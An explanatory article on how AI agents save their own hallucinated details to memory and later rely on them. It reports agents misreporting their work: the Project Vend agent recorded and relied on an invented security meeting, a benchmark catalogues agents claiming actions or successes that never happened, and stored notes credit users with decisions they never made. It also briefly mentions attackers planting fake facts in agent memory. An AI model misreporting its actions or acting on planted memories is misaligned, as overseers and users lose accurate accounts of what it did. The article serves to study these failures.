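# Hallucinated facts in the memory of AI agents

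## Agents, their memory, and hallucination

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools and keeping records as it goes. The model itself retains nothing between sessions, so the agent relies on these records. Language models also hallucinate, meaning they state things as fact that have no basis in their sources or in the world. An agent can therefore save a detail it made up, read it back weeks later as fact, and base further conclusions on it.

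The following example is invented, but the mechanism it shows is real. A kitchenware shop uses an agent to watch its stock and prepare orders. The agent drafts an order for glass jars from a supplier that is new to the shop. It needs the supplier's minimum order but has no document that gives one, so it guesses 500 units, an ordinary number for jars. Before the session ends, it saves a line to its notes: "Minimum order for jars: 500 units." Three weeks later, the shop is short of 120 jars. The agent starts a new session, opens its notes and finds the figure as an entry in its own records.

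### The agent loop and the context window

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. A fairly short program turns it into an agent by calling it again and again. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial from the AI company Anthropic, includes the full code for one. The program sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and all the messages so far. If the reply contains a tool call (a request to open a file, say), the program runs the tool, adds the result to the messages and sends everything back to the model. Otherwise, the loop stops and the reply is the answer. Agents can also plan, act on websites, run code and work with other agents, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to reconstruct what an agent did.

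The text an agent has to process keeps growing as it works. The amount a model can read at one time is its context window, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word. He's agent had to compare eight review documents on organisms used in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. Opening the first four took the context from about 1,000 tokens to 166,000 in a single step. By the end it had reached 335,000 tokens, 96% of them file contents. A model with a 200,000-token window could not finish this task, because the server would reject the request that exceeded the window and the agent would stop halfway. The model in He's run finished because it had a million-token window. But a model's recall gets worse as its window fills, an effect known as context rot, and every further step has to process everything again.

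A bigger context window only postpones the problem, because each new session starts with an empty one. A long window also seems to be a poor substitute for memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of linked tasks spread over several sessions. On that benchmark, replacing an agent that had active memory with a model that relied on long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%.

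### Kinds of memory store

A memory store is any record that outlives the context window. The simplest kind is a folder of notes files, such as the one kept by Claude Code, Anthropic's current coding agent. Anthropic's documentation describes an "auto memory", on by default in local sessions, in which the model saves notes about the user's preferences, corrections it has received, decisions and deadlines, and where to find things outside the project. At the start of each session, the program loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first. The model opens the more detailed files when it needs them. It is designed not to save anything it could work out from the code, which keeps the notes short but makes them more likely to be facts that cannot be checked against the project's files.

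In He's tutorial, an agent read four of the eight documents in one session and saved about 3,000 tokens of findings as notes. A later session had to cover all eight organisms and was told to rely on the notes for any organism they covered. It read the notes, opened only the other four documents, and peaked at 173,000 tokens, compared with 334,000 for the same task with an empty notes folder. It used fewer tokens because it did not reread the first four documents. If the first session had recorded a wrong lifespan for the killifish, the second would not have opened the document with the correct one.

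The program, rather than the model, triggers a summary. When the context passes a threshold (150,000 tokens by default in Anthropic's version), the program sends the model the transcript with a request for a summary, which then replaces the transcript. Anthropic calls this compaction. The default request is for "anything that would be helpful", including the state of the work and what the agent has learned, with no instruction to separate what the model read from what it inferred. In He's run, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced all eight documents. It contained all three of the central facts that He looked for but none of the three details from appendix tables. The agent then ran two searches and wrote its final answer without reopening any documents.

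A third design stores short, separate facts in a database. Mem0, a widely used open-source framework, does this and turns each fact into an embedding so that it can later search by meaning instead of exact words. An embedding is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.

Some agents also store lessons from failed attempts. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, the model writes an explanation of what went wrong after failing a task, and the program puts that text at the top of the next prompt. Du reports that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without it. ExpeL compares successful runs with failed ones and stores rules of thumb. Such lessons are inferred from events, so they can be wrong even when the agent recorded every event correctly.

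Several agents can also share documents. In MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, agents pass requirements and design specifications to one another. A simpler example is AGENTS.md, an instructions file in a code project that Claude Code and other coding tools can all read. Whoever reads a shared document sees the conclusion but not the work that led to it.

### Writing, managing and reading

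Researchers describe what all these stores have in common as a cycle of writing, managing and reading. Du puts it in two equations:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ that depends on its current input $x_t$, its goals $g_t$ and what the function $R$ reads from the memory $M_t$. The function $U$ then produces the next state of the memory from the old memory, the input, the action, the outside feedback $o_t$ and any reward signal $r_t$. Each action therefore affects the memory that later actions depend on, which is why Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

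In practice, different programs and models handle each stage, and each receives different text. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for the 2025 version of its framework, which the developers have since revised.

Mem0 begins writing to memory when a new pair of messages arrives, typically one from the user and one from the assistant. It builds a prompt from a running summary of the conversation, the ten messages before the pair, and the pair itself. A model reads this prompt and returns a list of candidate facts. The model has only the conversation, so it can't check those facts against a price list or with the supplier. If the shop's agent had used Mem0, the prompt would have included the agent's guess of 500 alongside what the shopkeeper actually said. Rewriting conversation or notes into short standalone facts is usually called consolidation, and it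 can remove expressions of doubt along with padding.

In the managing stage, the program searches the database for the ten entries most similar to each candidate. A model is given the candidate and those entries and picks one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing entry, delete an entry that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. This tests whether entries agree with one another, but not whether they are true. If there is no earlier entry on the supplier's terms, "500 units" contradicts nothing and is added. The model's choice can also damage entries that were fine. In an example from *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a very small model overwrote a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while a larger model from the same family kept the fact about the car.

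An agent reads its memory in two steps. The first is retrieval, a search that picks stored entries and puts them into the context window. In the Mem0 version that Mao and colleagues studied, the program compares embeddings, without using a language model, and takes the five closest entries. This search measures only similarity, so a false entry about minimum orders closely matches a question about minimum orders. In the second step, a model answers with those five entries in its context window, but without the conversation they came from.

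When an agent keeps a notes folder, the same model does the task, picks what to save and edits the files, all through tool calls. When the shop's agent saves a note, it still has the whole session in its context window, in which no document gives the figure. Three weeks later, the new session has only the line in the file. According to *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), existing systems typically depend on storage rules that people write by hand, while recent work lets agents decide more of what to store. In one established pattern, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) traces to a system called MemGPT, the agent retrieves memories before it responds and picks what to store afterwards. Special markers in the model's output trigger the searches and writes.

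When a stage goes wrong, the system doesn't crash, the extracted facts look well formed, and the final answer is fluent, so Mao and colleagues call these failures silent by construction. They gave a strong language model the record of each faulty run and asked it to name the stage at fault, which it did correctly 73.1% of the time. Their own method, which examines activity inside the model, was correct 76.2% of the time. Even someone who knows that an answer is wrong will therefore often look for the cause in the wrong place. The memory entry that led to an action also may not justify the action. Wang and colleagues write that "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing".

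### Why a guess looks like a fact

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model guessed on all three attempts, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation is that models learn patterns, but some facts don't follow any. Spelling and the form of a sentence about a birthday both follow patterns, so a model that has processed enough text nearly always gets them right. The date itself follows no pattern, and the model writes an equally well-formed sentence whether or not the training text supplied the date.

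Kalai and colleagues make this precise by way of an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Leaving out correction terms that are small in the cases of interest, they prove that

$$\text{rate of generated errors} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{rate of sorting mistakes}$$

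and the result holds even if the training text contains no errors at all. Where facts are arbitrary, a model can't sort the ones it has never met, so it will also generate false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, for instance, one should expect a model fresh from its first stage of training to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. A minimum order that a small supplier quotes only to its customers probably occurs in no training text whatever.

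Later training ought to teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it doesn't know. But most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can raise a model's score and never lowers it. The guess also has to be specific, since "September 30" can score where "sometime in autumn" won't. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on their ratings then rewards confident fabrication.

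A model's tone is a poor guide to what it knows. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that small Japanese models trained on Wikipedia expressed uncertainty in at most 0.7% of cases and described time machines in the same tone as real things. How often a model hedged depended on the style of its training text. But these models were small and not trained on human ratings, and larger models do carry some usable signal of their own uncertainty.

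In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) collected published measurements of how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For realistic factual questions, the results cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation at 0.71, reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% requires withholding 52% of its correct answers. Developers are often unwilling to accept that loss, so the models answer anyway. Yona and colleagues would also reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors and treat a wrong figure with an honest hedge as a hypothesis. Under that definition, a note reading "minimum order perhaps 500, not checked" would not be a hallucination even if the figure were wrong.

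The best current models guess much less than the birthday test might suggest. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark published by Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial answer or none, on the questions it fails to get right. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, and the next two models have rates of 11% and 14%. A model can achieve a low rate by recognizing what it doesn't know or by declining often, and this measure doesn't separate the two. Models also still have many questions on which they could guess, since the highest accuracy on the same benchmark, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, is 68%.

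An agent can look things up, while a model answering from memory can't. Yona and colleagues argue that this makes awareness of uncertainty more important, because a model without it can't tell when a search is worthwhile. The shop's agent could have checked the minimum order by emailing the supplier, but it had no reason to do so unless it treated 500 as a guess at the time.

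## What counts as a hallucinated memory

A hallucinated memory is a false detail that an agent produced itself, saved, retrieved in a later step, and then relied on as something it knows. The shop's figure of 500 is one if the supplier's real minimum is, say, 100. If any part of this definition isn't met, the problem is a different one and often needs a different remedy.

### What each condition excludes

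Suppose the real minimum happens to be 500. The agent had no basis for the figure, but the note is true and an order that follows it will go through. A lucky guess is therefore an unsupported memory but not a hallucinated one. Saving guesses is still a bad habit, because the agent would have saved a wrong figure in the same way, and nothing in the notes file distinguishes a correct guess from a wrong one. An auditor who compares the notes with the agent's documents will flag both, and can then phone the supplier to find out which is wrong.

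The detail must also have been false when the agent wrote it. Say the supplier's price list gave a minimum of 100 in March, the agent copied it correctly, and the supplier raised the minimum to 250 in June. By July the note is a stale fact. Dating each entry and occasionally rechecking the source will catch most stale facts. Neither helps much with the invented 500, which was wrong when the agent saved it and has no source to check.

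Other errors come from outside the agent. If a shopkeeper misremembers the minimum or the supplier's website contains a typo, an agent that copies the error stores a falsehood it didn't invent. A planted fact also comes from outside, but someone intends the agent to store it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, an August 2026 article on work by the security researchers at Forcepoint X-Labs, describes agents that retrieve a planted fact weeks later and rely on it in unrelated tasks. Planted and hallucinated facts can therefore do the same damage once stored. An agent can guard against planted facts by treating outside text with suspicion, but this doesn't protect it from its own guesses.

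It isn't always obvious which models belong to "the agent", because one may do the task while others summarize, extract facts or keep logs. It seems best to include every model that writes to the memory store, even those that ran in earlier sessions. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *my system denied having memories even though they were*, describes a logging component that recorded a refusal that never happened. The main system treated the record as its own memory and added details to it. Nobody outside the system supplied that refusal, so it would be strange to class it as a planted fact just because a different component wrote it.

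A hallucination that isn't saved to the agent's memory store normally ends with the session. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, uses the term "memory hallucination" for lapses within one long interaction, such as forgetting the user's request or getting a party's name or a sum of money wrong. In those cases, the agent fails to use correct text from earlier in the conversation. By contrast, an agent with a hallucinated memory accurately reads notes that are wrong.

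The agent must also retrieve the saved entry and rely on it. If the shop never orders jars again, no search returns the entry and it has no effect. An agent can also retrieve a false entry without relying on it, for instance if it notices that the figure has no source and checks with the supplier. Reliance is the hardest condition to establish from outside, because an agent that orders 500 jars may have followed its notes or made the same guess again. Someone has to rerun the task without the entry to tell which.

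### Three published definitions

Three papers from 2025 and 2026 define similar failures under different names, and they disagree about several of these cases.

Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, describe "memory confabulation" in agents built on Reflexion, a method in which a model writes an explanation of each failed attempt. The agent stores a false account of the task or of its failure and keeps acting on it over many attempts, even though the program restates the correct task each time. The term comes from psychology, where it means mistaking something invented for something observed. Dixit and colleagues distinguish memory confabulation from ordinary hallucination, which they treat as a single error in a single output. A confabulated memory returns as part of the agent's input, and later reflections reinforce it.

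This comes close to a hallucinated memory but demands more, since evidence against the false belief has to be in front of the agent. Nothing in the shop's new session contradicts 500, so the jars wouldn't qualify. For counting cases, Dixit and colleagues use a much cruder test that they can run on old logs. A reflection $r_t$ on a task $\tau$ is confabulated if it omits the object that the task is about:

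$$\mathrm{obj}(\tau) \notin r_t$$

If the task is to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, the paper counts any reflection that doesn't mention the mug as a confabulation. It acknowledges that a reflection can mention the mug and still misdiagnose the failure. But treating an omission as sufficient proof of confabulation seems too strong, because "Open the cupboard before reaching into it" might be a correct and useful lesson.

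Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, write of "memory contamination", meaning that hallucinated facts build up in a store and cause further errors. Their measure is the contamination rate,

$$\rho = \frac{|\{m \in M : \mathrm{Verify}(m) = \mathrm{False}\}|}{|M|}$$

where $M$ is the store and Verify checks an entry $m$ against the conversation turn, document or tool output it came from. In their example, the source gives 2012 as the year Alice graduated and the entry gives 2015. The rate weighs all entries equally. One false entry among 200 gives a rate of 0.5%, whether the agent reads it before every order or never.

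An entry checked against its source can pass even if the agent made it up. If the source is the agent's own turn, in which it guessed 500, an entry with the figure 500 matches. Zhang and Li's definition covers entries that a model garbled during extraction, but it can miss entries faithfully extracted from something the agent had already made up. Their false test facts also differ from hallucinated memories because the errors were introduced deliberately. They had a model alter single details, such as "moved from Sweden" to "moved from Germany", until half of the test facts were false. Such experiments can show whether a check detects false entries, but not how often an agent invents them.

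The term is not settled. *MemGuard* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses "heterogeneous memory contamination" for the mixing of lasting facts, single events and rules of behaviour, so that an agent treats one as if it were another. The definition also covers outdated and incomplete entries. Contamination figures based on this definition and on Zhang and Li's would measure different things.

*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for memory systems, gives the broadest of the three definitions. It uses "memory hallucination" to cover fabricated entries, outdated entries, unresolved conflicts, missing information and faulty retrieval. Under this definition, a system that fails to record a user's promotion hallucinates, even though it has made nothing up.

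Chen and colleagues have a language model score each stored entry from 0 to 2. An entry gets 2 if the dialogue or the reference answers support everything in it, 1 if they support only part, and 0 if they support nothing. The scoring instructions call an entry that gets 0 a "hallucinated memory" and forbid any use of outside knowledge. That ban makes sense for the benchmark because its 20 users are fictional, so there are no facts about them outside the dialogues to check. In a real shop, the same rule would mark an unsupported guess as a hallucination even if it happened to be true.

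The rule also has a gap. The dialogue includes the assistant's turns, so an entry that repeats something the assistant invented can count as supported. Chen and colleagues cover this with a separate measure, False Memory Resistance. They insert 2,648 false details that the user neither confirms nor denies into the assistant's turns, and measure the share that the memory system doesn't store. Of the tests in the three papers, this is the closest to what happened with the jars.

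The table applies the definitions to five kinds of entry, assuming that the agent later retrieves each one and relies on it.

| Stored entry | Memory confabulation | Memory contamination (Verify) | Memory hallucination | Hallucinated memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user gave 2012 and the extracting model wrote 2015 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent made a false guess and the extracting model copied it | No | No, if the agent's turn is the source | Yes, if the user never confirmed it | Yes |
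| A wrong account of a failed attempt, kept despite contrary evidence | Yes | Yes, if the record of the attempt contradicts it | Outside the benchmark, which covers facts about users | Yes |
| A fact that was true when stored and has since changed | No | No | Yes | No |
| A true guess that the source doesn't support | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the disagreement is about whether a memory entry has to match its source or the world. Matching the source is much easier to test because the source is available when the agent writes the entry. But a rate measured this way includes guesses that happen to be true and can leave out fabrications that a model copied faithfully from the source, so it isn't a rate of hallucinated memories.

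### Three documented cases

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, under the name Claudius. It had a tool for keeping notes. On 31 March, Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent person at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model can't do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

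Claudius's notes then recorded a meeting with the security staff that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned at the meeting that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a real person. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

Claudius invented the meeting, recorded it in its notes, and relied on it when explaining itself to the staff. Anthropic doesn't report whether Claudius read the notes before giving that explanation. The invented meeting may still have been in its context window, in which case the notes recorded the hallucination but weren't the source of the explanation. Claudius also hallucinated a payment account and gave it to customers "for a time", and it may have taken the number from its notes or repeated it from earlier messages. Project Vend is therefore good evidence that an agent will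 save an event that never happened, but weaker evidence that it will read that record back later. Claudius also ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is far behind current models.

Retrieval is much better documented in a case from April 2026. In *Sonnet hallucinated. My agent stored it as fact*, the developer חן describes asking a personal agent about "Claude Mythos". The agent normally used a model on the developer's own computer, but that model was timing out, so the program sent the question to Anthropic's Sonnet. Sonnet answered that Claude Mythos was "folklore about Claude AI, not an actual model". The local model was also supposed to verify claims, so nothing checked the answer before it was stored. A summarizing step turned the conversation into database rows, several tagged "fact". One read "Claude Mythos is not a real AI model or cybersecurity system". Another row with the same tag accurately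 recorded that the user had been asking about a possible cybersecurity model.

Four days later, in a new session, the agent repeated the denial. When the developer challenged it, it retrieved the rows from its own database and presented them as established fact. It's hard to know how much the rows contributed to the repeated answer, because Sonnet might well have denied the model's existence again without them.

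One reader of the post asked whether חן had checked that Claude Mythos existed. If it didn't, the agent's memory had been right and its owner had overruled it because of a rumour. The developer replied with pages that Anthropic had published on 7 April, ten days before the original question. The programmer Simon Willison's weblog also has 49 posts under a tag for Anthropic's Mythos-class models (Willison, 2026). The agent's denial that the model existed was already false when the agent stored it, so it was not a stale fact.

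Sonnet couldn't answer correctly because its training had presumably ended before the announcement. But that gave it no basis for calling the name folklore, when it could have said it had no information. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for wrong answers that persist across different prompt wordings and random settings, and suggests that one cause is the absence of the fact from the training data. Sonnet's answer looks like such a case, although the developer didn't repeat the question under different settings.

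In *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, Philip Ward (2026) describes a false memory about who made a decision. Ward was reading an agent's reasoning during a software task and saw a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way". Ward had not decided that and wanted the opposite. The agent wasn't sure where the line came from; Ward attributes it to an earlier agent that had written it in a document. Ward stopped the agent and gave it the real decision, and it corrected the document. Ward says this has happened a few times.

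Ward regards the entry as a hallucination that an agent saved. But nobody traced the session in which it began, so an earlier agent may instead have picked the approach itself and recorded it as Ward's choice. Ward observes that agents habitually describe shared work with phrases such as "we decided" and "you approved". In either case, "Ward decided this" is false, an agent wrote it, and a later agent retrieved it and acted on it, so the entry meets all five conditions.

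The case shows that "false" has to apply to everything the entry asserts, including who said or decided something. A plan to build software in a certain way is neither true nor false. If an earlier agent had chosen the plan and the document had said so, the entry would have been accurate, and Ward would simply have disagreed with the plan.

### How false details get in

Sometimes the memory system treats the agent's own words as evidence. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the assistant tells a user, "I remember you mentioned that your friends Linda and Mark supported you". The user thanks it and talks about Linda and Joseph. The system stores Mark, a name only the assistant had used. The Mythos rows came about the same way, because the summarizing step treated an answer from Sonnet as a finding.

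Agents also make false statements about their own work. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, has separate labels for reporting an action that isn't in the log, reporting success when the task failed, and describing a file or other result that doesn't exist. It distinguishes describing a nonexistent result from forgetting one that does exist. A user may notice such an error in a chat, but if an agent falsely writes "emailed the supplier, terms confirmed" in a progress file, the next session will read that as a finished task.

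Inference beyond what the user said is harder to spot, because the entry starts from something the user did say. In an example from Ha and colleagues, a user mentions that a friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system stores "Ibuprofen is effective for headaches" and omits the warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. This case is awkward for a definition that depends on falsehood, because the stored sentence is broadly true as a statement about medicine, even though the conversation didn't establish it. It becomes dangerous when the agent treats it as advice for a user with asthma. An entry such as "ibuprofen is safe for this user" would clearly be a hallucinated memory.

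An agent can also misdiagnose its own failure. Reflexion agents often learn only that an attempt failed, not which step went wrong, but must still write an explanation. In one task that Dixit and colleagues examined, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its stored reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. Someone who read one without the task description would have no reason to doubt it.

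A memory can misattribute correct content, as in Ward's case, or invented content. Claudius's notes credited the April Fool's explanation to Anthropic's security staff, who would have been in a position to know, but Claudius had made up both the explanation and the meeting.

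## How storage removes doubt and source

In many memory systems, a model rewrites an agent's words before storing them, and the rewrite can remove the agent's doubt. The shop's agent might have written, "The minimum order is probably 500, I think." Anyone who read that three weeks later would have a reason to email the supplier before ordering. But the later session receives only the stored entry, which reads "Minimum order: 500 units."

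This rewriting is called consolidation. The term comes from research on human memory, where it means the process that stabilizes single experiences and integrates them into long-term memory (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, 2026). In an agent, it can be as simple as one call to a language model, with a prompt that describes what an entry should look like. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted prompts from four memory systems (Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta) to a common format. The prompts require each entry to be a concise declarative sentence that keeps exact values.

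A prompt like that requires the model to keep "minimum order" and "500". The model drops "I think" because a standalone fact has no speaker, and "probably" because it isn't a value and the sentence is shorter without it. The version based on Graphiti also forbids "confidence commentary". Losing the hedge in this way is called de-hedging, or laundering in some papers. The finished entry has also lost its source, since nothing in it shows that the figure came from the agent and not from a price list. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, argue that storing everything as the same kind of plain text removes the cues an agent would need to tell what it observed from what it inferred.

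### An experiment with an access-control agent

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with an agent that controls access to resources. There are four clearance levels: viewer, editor, admin and owner. A fictional employee, Alice, is a viewer, but a chat message mentions that she has become an admin. A memory system processes the message, and in a later session the agent receives the stored entry along with requests for access. It must grant or deny each request, or escalate it if it can't reliably determine her clearance. Because Kwon set Alice's true clearance, any grant above viewer level is an error.

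Two of the memory systems, Mem0 and LangMem, use a language model to consolidate messages. A third, built as a control, saves every message word for word. In one test message, the sender complains about a broken coffee machine and then adds, "Alice made admin last Friday, anyway talk soon". Mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Both consolidating systems turned the remark into an unqualified fact in all ten runs and again across five different wordings, which the control never did.

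The contrast is good evidence that consolidation removes the source of a remark, but weaker evidence about what happens to words like "probably". Kwon describes the remarks as hedged, but none of the five wordings contains "probably" or anything like it, and one begins "Please remember that Alice is an administrator now". In storage, the remarks mainly lose the fact that somebody mentioned the promotion in passing. The scoring also checks for a source rather than for doubt, counting an entry as laundered if it asserts the clearance without a marker such as "said", "noted" or "user:". The verbatim store writes "user:" in front of each message, so it could only score zero.

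To check whether the result depended on one model, Kwon ran Mem0 with four extraction models and counted the entries that carried no mark of uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o mini produced such entries for four of the five wordings, and Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B did so for all five. The same reservation applies here, because the wordings expressed so little uncertainty to begin with. GPT-4o mini often kept the source, with phrases like "a user noted".

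A smaller test used real hedges on Zep, which stores facts as links in a graph and reconciles new statements with old ones. Kwon gave it claims about twelve people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it dropped the attribution from all 12 claims attributed to someone. It also dropped "rumor has it" in 11 of 12 cases, leaving a plain statement that the person was promoted. Zep keeps the original message next to the graph, but an agent that retrieves the link gets the plain statement. A model seems able to treat "probably" as part of the claim without doing the same for "a colleague told me". In the shop's case, "probably 500" would therefore be more likely to survive than "500, according to someone on a forum".

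Rewriting removes the doubt from a claim, and Kwon found that the search is not at fault. The search compares embeddings, not the texts themselves, but the embeddings still contain the doubt. A simple classifier could separate the embeddings of hedged and flat claims without error, including for people it hadn't been trained on. The doubt has little effect on the search, however. Claims with "probably", "might" or "reportedly" scored 0.91 or 0.92 for similarity to the flat claim, about the same as a confident paraphrase at 0.90. A search will therefore return a hedged entry as readily as a flat one, with the hedge intact if the store kept it.

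The loss matters because the agents in this study mostly discounted "probably" and obeyed flat statements, whatever source the statement named.

### A correction the store never saw

This can happen without an attacker. Kwon also wrote longer sessions in which someone truthfully mentions Alice's promotion, other topics follow, and she later goes back to being a viewer. In four of these sessions, the conversation mentions her return to viewer. Both products recorded it, and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests. In another four, she became a viewer again somewhere the store couldn't access. Both products kept the promotion as a confident statement in all four, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of the requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

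The stored promotion is out of date. Consolidation didn't cause the whole error, since no memory system can store a correction it never receives. But it did remove the sign that the promotion was an aside in an old chat, which could have prompted a check. Kwon writes that the stored fact carries no trace of its age, which isn't quite true of Mem0, whose entry gives the approximate date of the promotion. LangMem's entry says that Alice was promoted "last week", which is more misleading than no date once a week has passed.

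Kwon constructed all of these scenarios, with only a handful of items in each. The models ran at a setting that makes their output nearly repeatable, so the percentages describe these cases exactly but can't be generalized. They show that consolidation can do this in widely used software, but not how often it does so in real use.

### How other studies measured the loss

Zhan and colleagues ran a much larger test of lost sources. They inserted invented claims into 50 customer-service conversations, using two versions of each claim. In one, the user states the claim directly. In the other, it comes from a source the agent shouldn't treat as the user's word, such as a third-party report inside a tool result that gives the user's home city as "Asterhaven". They ran seven memory-writing prompts on seven models, with 350 pairs for each combination, and had another language model classify the resulting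 memory entries.

For the claims that didn't come from the user, the average results were:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Not stored | 74.0% |
| Stored with its source or doubt intact | 8.2% |
| Stored as if it had the user's authority | 17.8% |

Most of these claims never reached the store, which offers some protection. Of those that did, about two-thirds lost the limits that their source had placed on them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, storing 30.4% of all such claims without those limits. GPT-5.5 had the lowest, at 5.2%, in large part because it stored few of these claims in any form. Prompt wording helped less than one might hope. The LangMem prompt includes an instruction to caveat uncertain or reported information, but the average with it was still 16.0%.

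In one of the seven types of claim, the assistant proposes a lasting choice and the user neither accepts nor repeats it, but the memory entry records it as the user's decision. This closely resembles the false memory that Ward found. An agent's idea can be stored as the user's instruction in this way even if no model invents an event.

In a follow-up, *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) gave an unmodified copy of Mem0 ten statements of explicit hearsay, filling a gap left by the earlier wordings. Mem0 stored eight of them, and a program that compares each entry with its source flagged five of the eight for losing something. The program also wrongly flagged one of five well-sourced statements. The loss is clear in one entry, whose source was "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg". The entry says she "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026". It omits that this was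 a rumour and adds a date that nobody supplied. If that date is wrong, the storage step has itself produced a hallucinated memory.

*FACTWASH* also provides the best evidence that de-hedging doesn't explain every misleading entry. Kwon sorted entries that would mislead a later reader by what had gone wrong. A lost hedge, source, negation or scope explained 11 of 20 such entries from conversations written to contain hearsay, but only 2 of 29 from real business email. The other 27 email entries were wrong, invented or inferred. One read "Lynn works with Steve in logistics", although the email had only asked the two of them whether logistics could build a report. The exact proportions are uncertain because one person did the labelling, and a second pass over 40 items matched the first on only 70% of them, but the difference between the two settings is large enough to take seriously. A memory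 system that kept every hedge would still store many falsehoods in settings where people rarely pass on rumours.

Consolidation also removes doubt about how long a fact will stay true. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, compared pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model stored the first as a settled fact ("The user works at Corvida") and kept the second as it was. The reverse never happened. Mem0 also dropped "for now" from 91 of 128 entries and "at the moment" from 104, usually leaving only a date. The effect was weaker on real statements from existing collections of conversations, where each of the three main models turned between 5 and 9 of fewer than 30 comparable cases into settled facts. Such an entry is not false when the model writes it, but it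 contains less to indicate in a later session that it may be out of date.

### Rewriting the same entry again

Many systems consolidate more than once, merging and tidying old entries as new ones arrive. Each pass starts from the previous version, so a hedge dropped in one pass is missing from the input to the next.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed entries through repeated rewriting and checked whether each still correctly presented its content as planned, uncertain or having actually happened. With the model Gemma, this status had changed in 15.8% of entries after the first extraction and in 78.1% by the fourth round. With Qwen, the share rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. They call these trends descriptive because the set of entries and some settings also changed between rounds, so repetition may not account for the whole rise. In one of their examples, the status changed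 without repeated rewriting, and a fictional user who "aspires" to establish a sports academy appears in memory as someone who "is actively building" it.

A store can keep links to the original passages so that someone can check an entry later, but the links may be incomplete. In Liu and Zhao's sample of 400 entries from two collections, the passages that the writing model had cited were not enough to support 42.5% of entries in one collection and 51.0% in the other. A wider search of the earlier conversation found support for about 60% of these inadequately supported entries, so the storage step had often failed to keep links to evidence that existed.

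### Prompts and formats that keep the hedge

The obvious remedy is to tell the extracting model to keep the doubt. Kwon's default prompt in *Manufactured Confidence* tells the model to write short standalone facts "that a later agent can rely on", which comes close to telling it to sound certain. An alternative prompt tells it to keep any hedge, attribution or sign of casualness, and "never upgrade a tentative claim into a settled fact". With hearsay about Alice, this reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% and raised the share of requests the agent escalated from 35% to 70%. The store still captured the claim in all five cases. Confident, authoritative statements stayed that way, so the agent acted on them without needless escalation. The prompt missed some wordings, which the model still stored as plain facts, and Kwon did not test it in a full memory system.

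Zhan and colleagues found a similar improvement with far more cases. When they forced the models to store claims from unsuitable sources, 55.8% of the claims lost the limits of their source. Adding an instruction to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement cut this to 9.9%, and the models stored almost as many claims as before. Roughly one stored claim in eight still had more authority than it should have.

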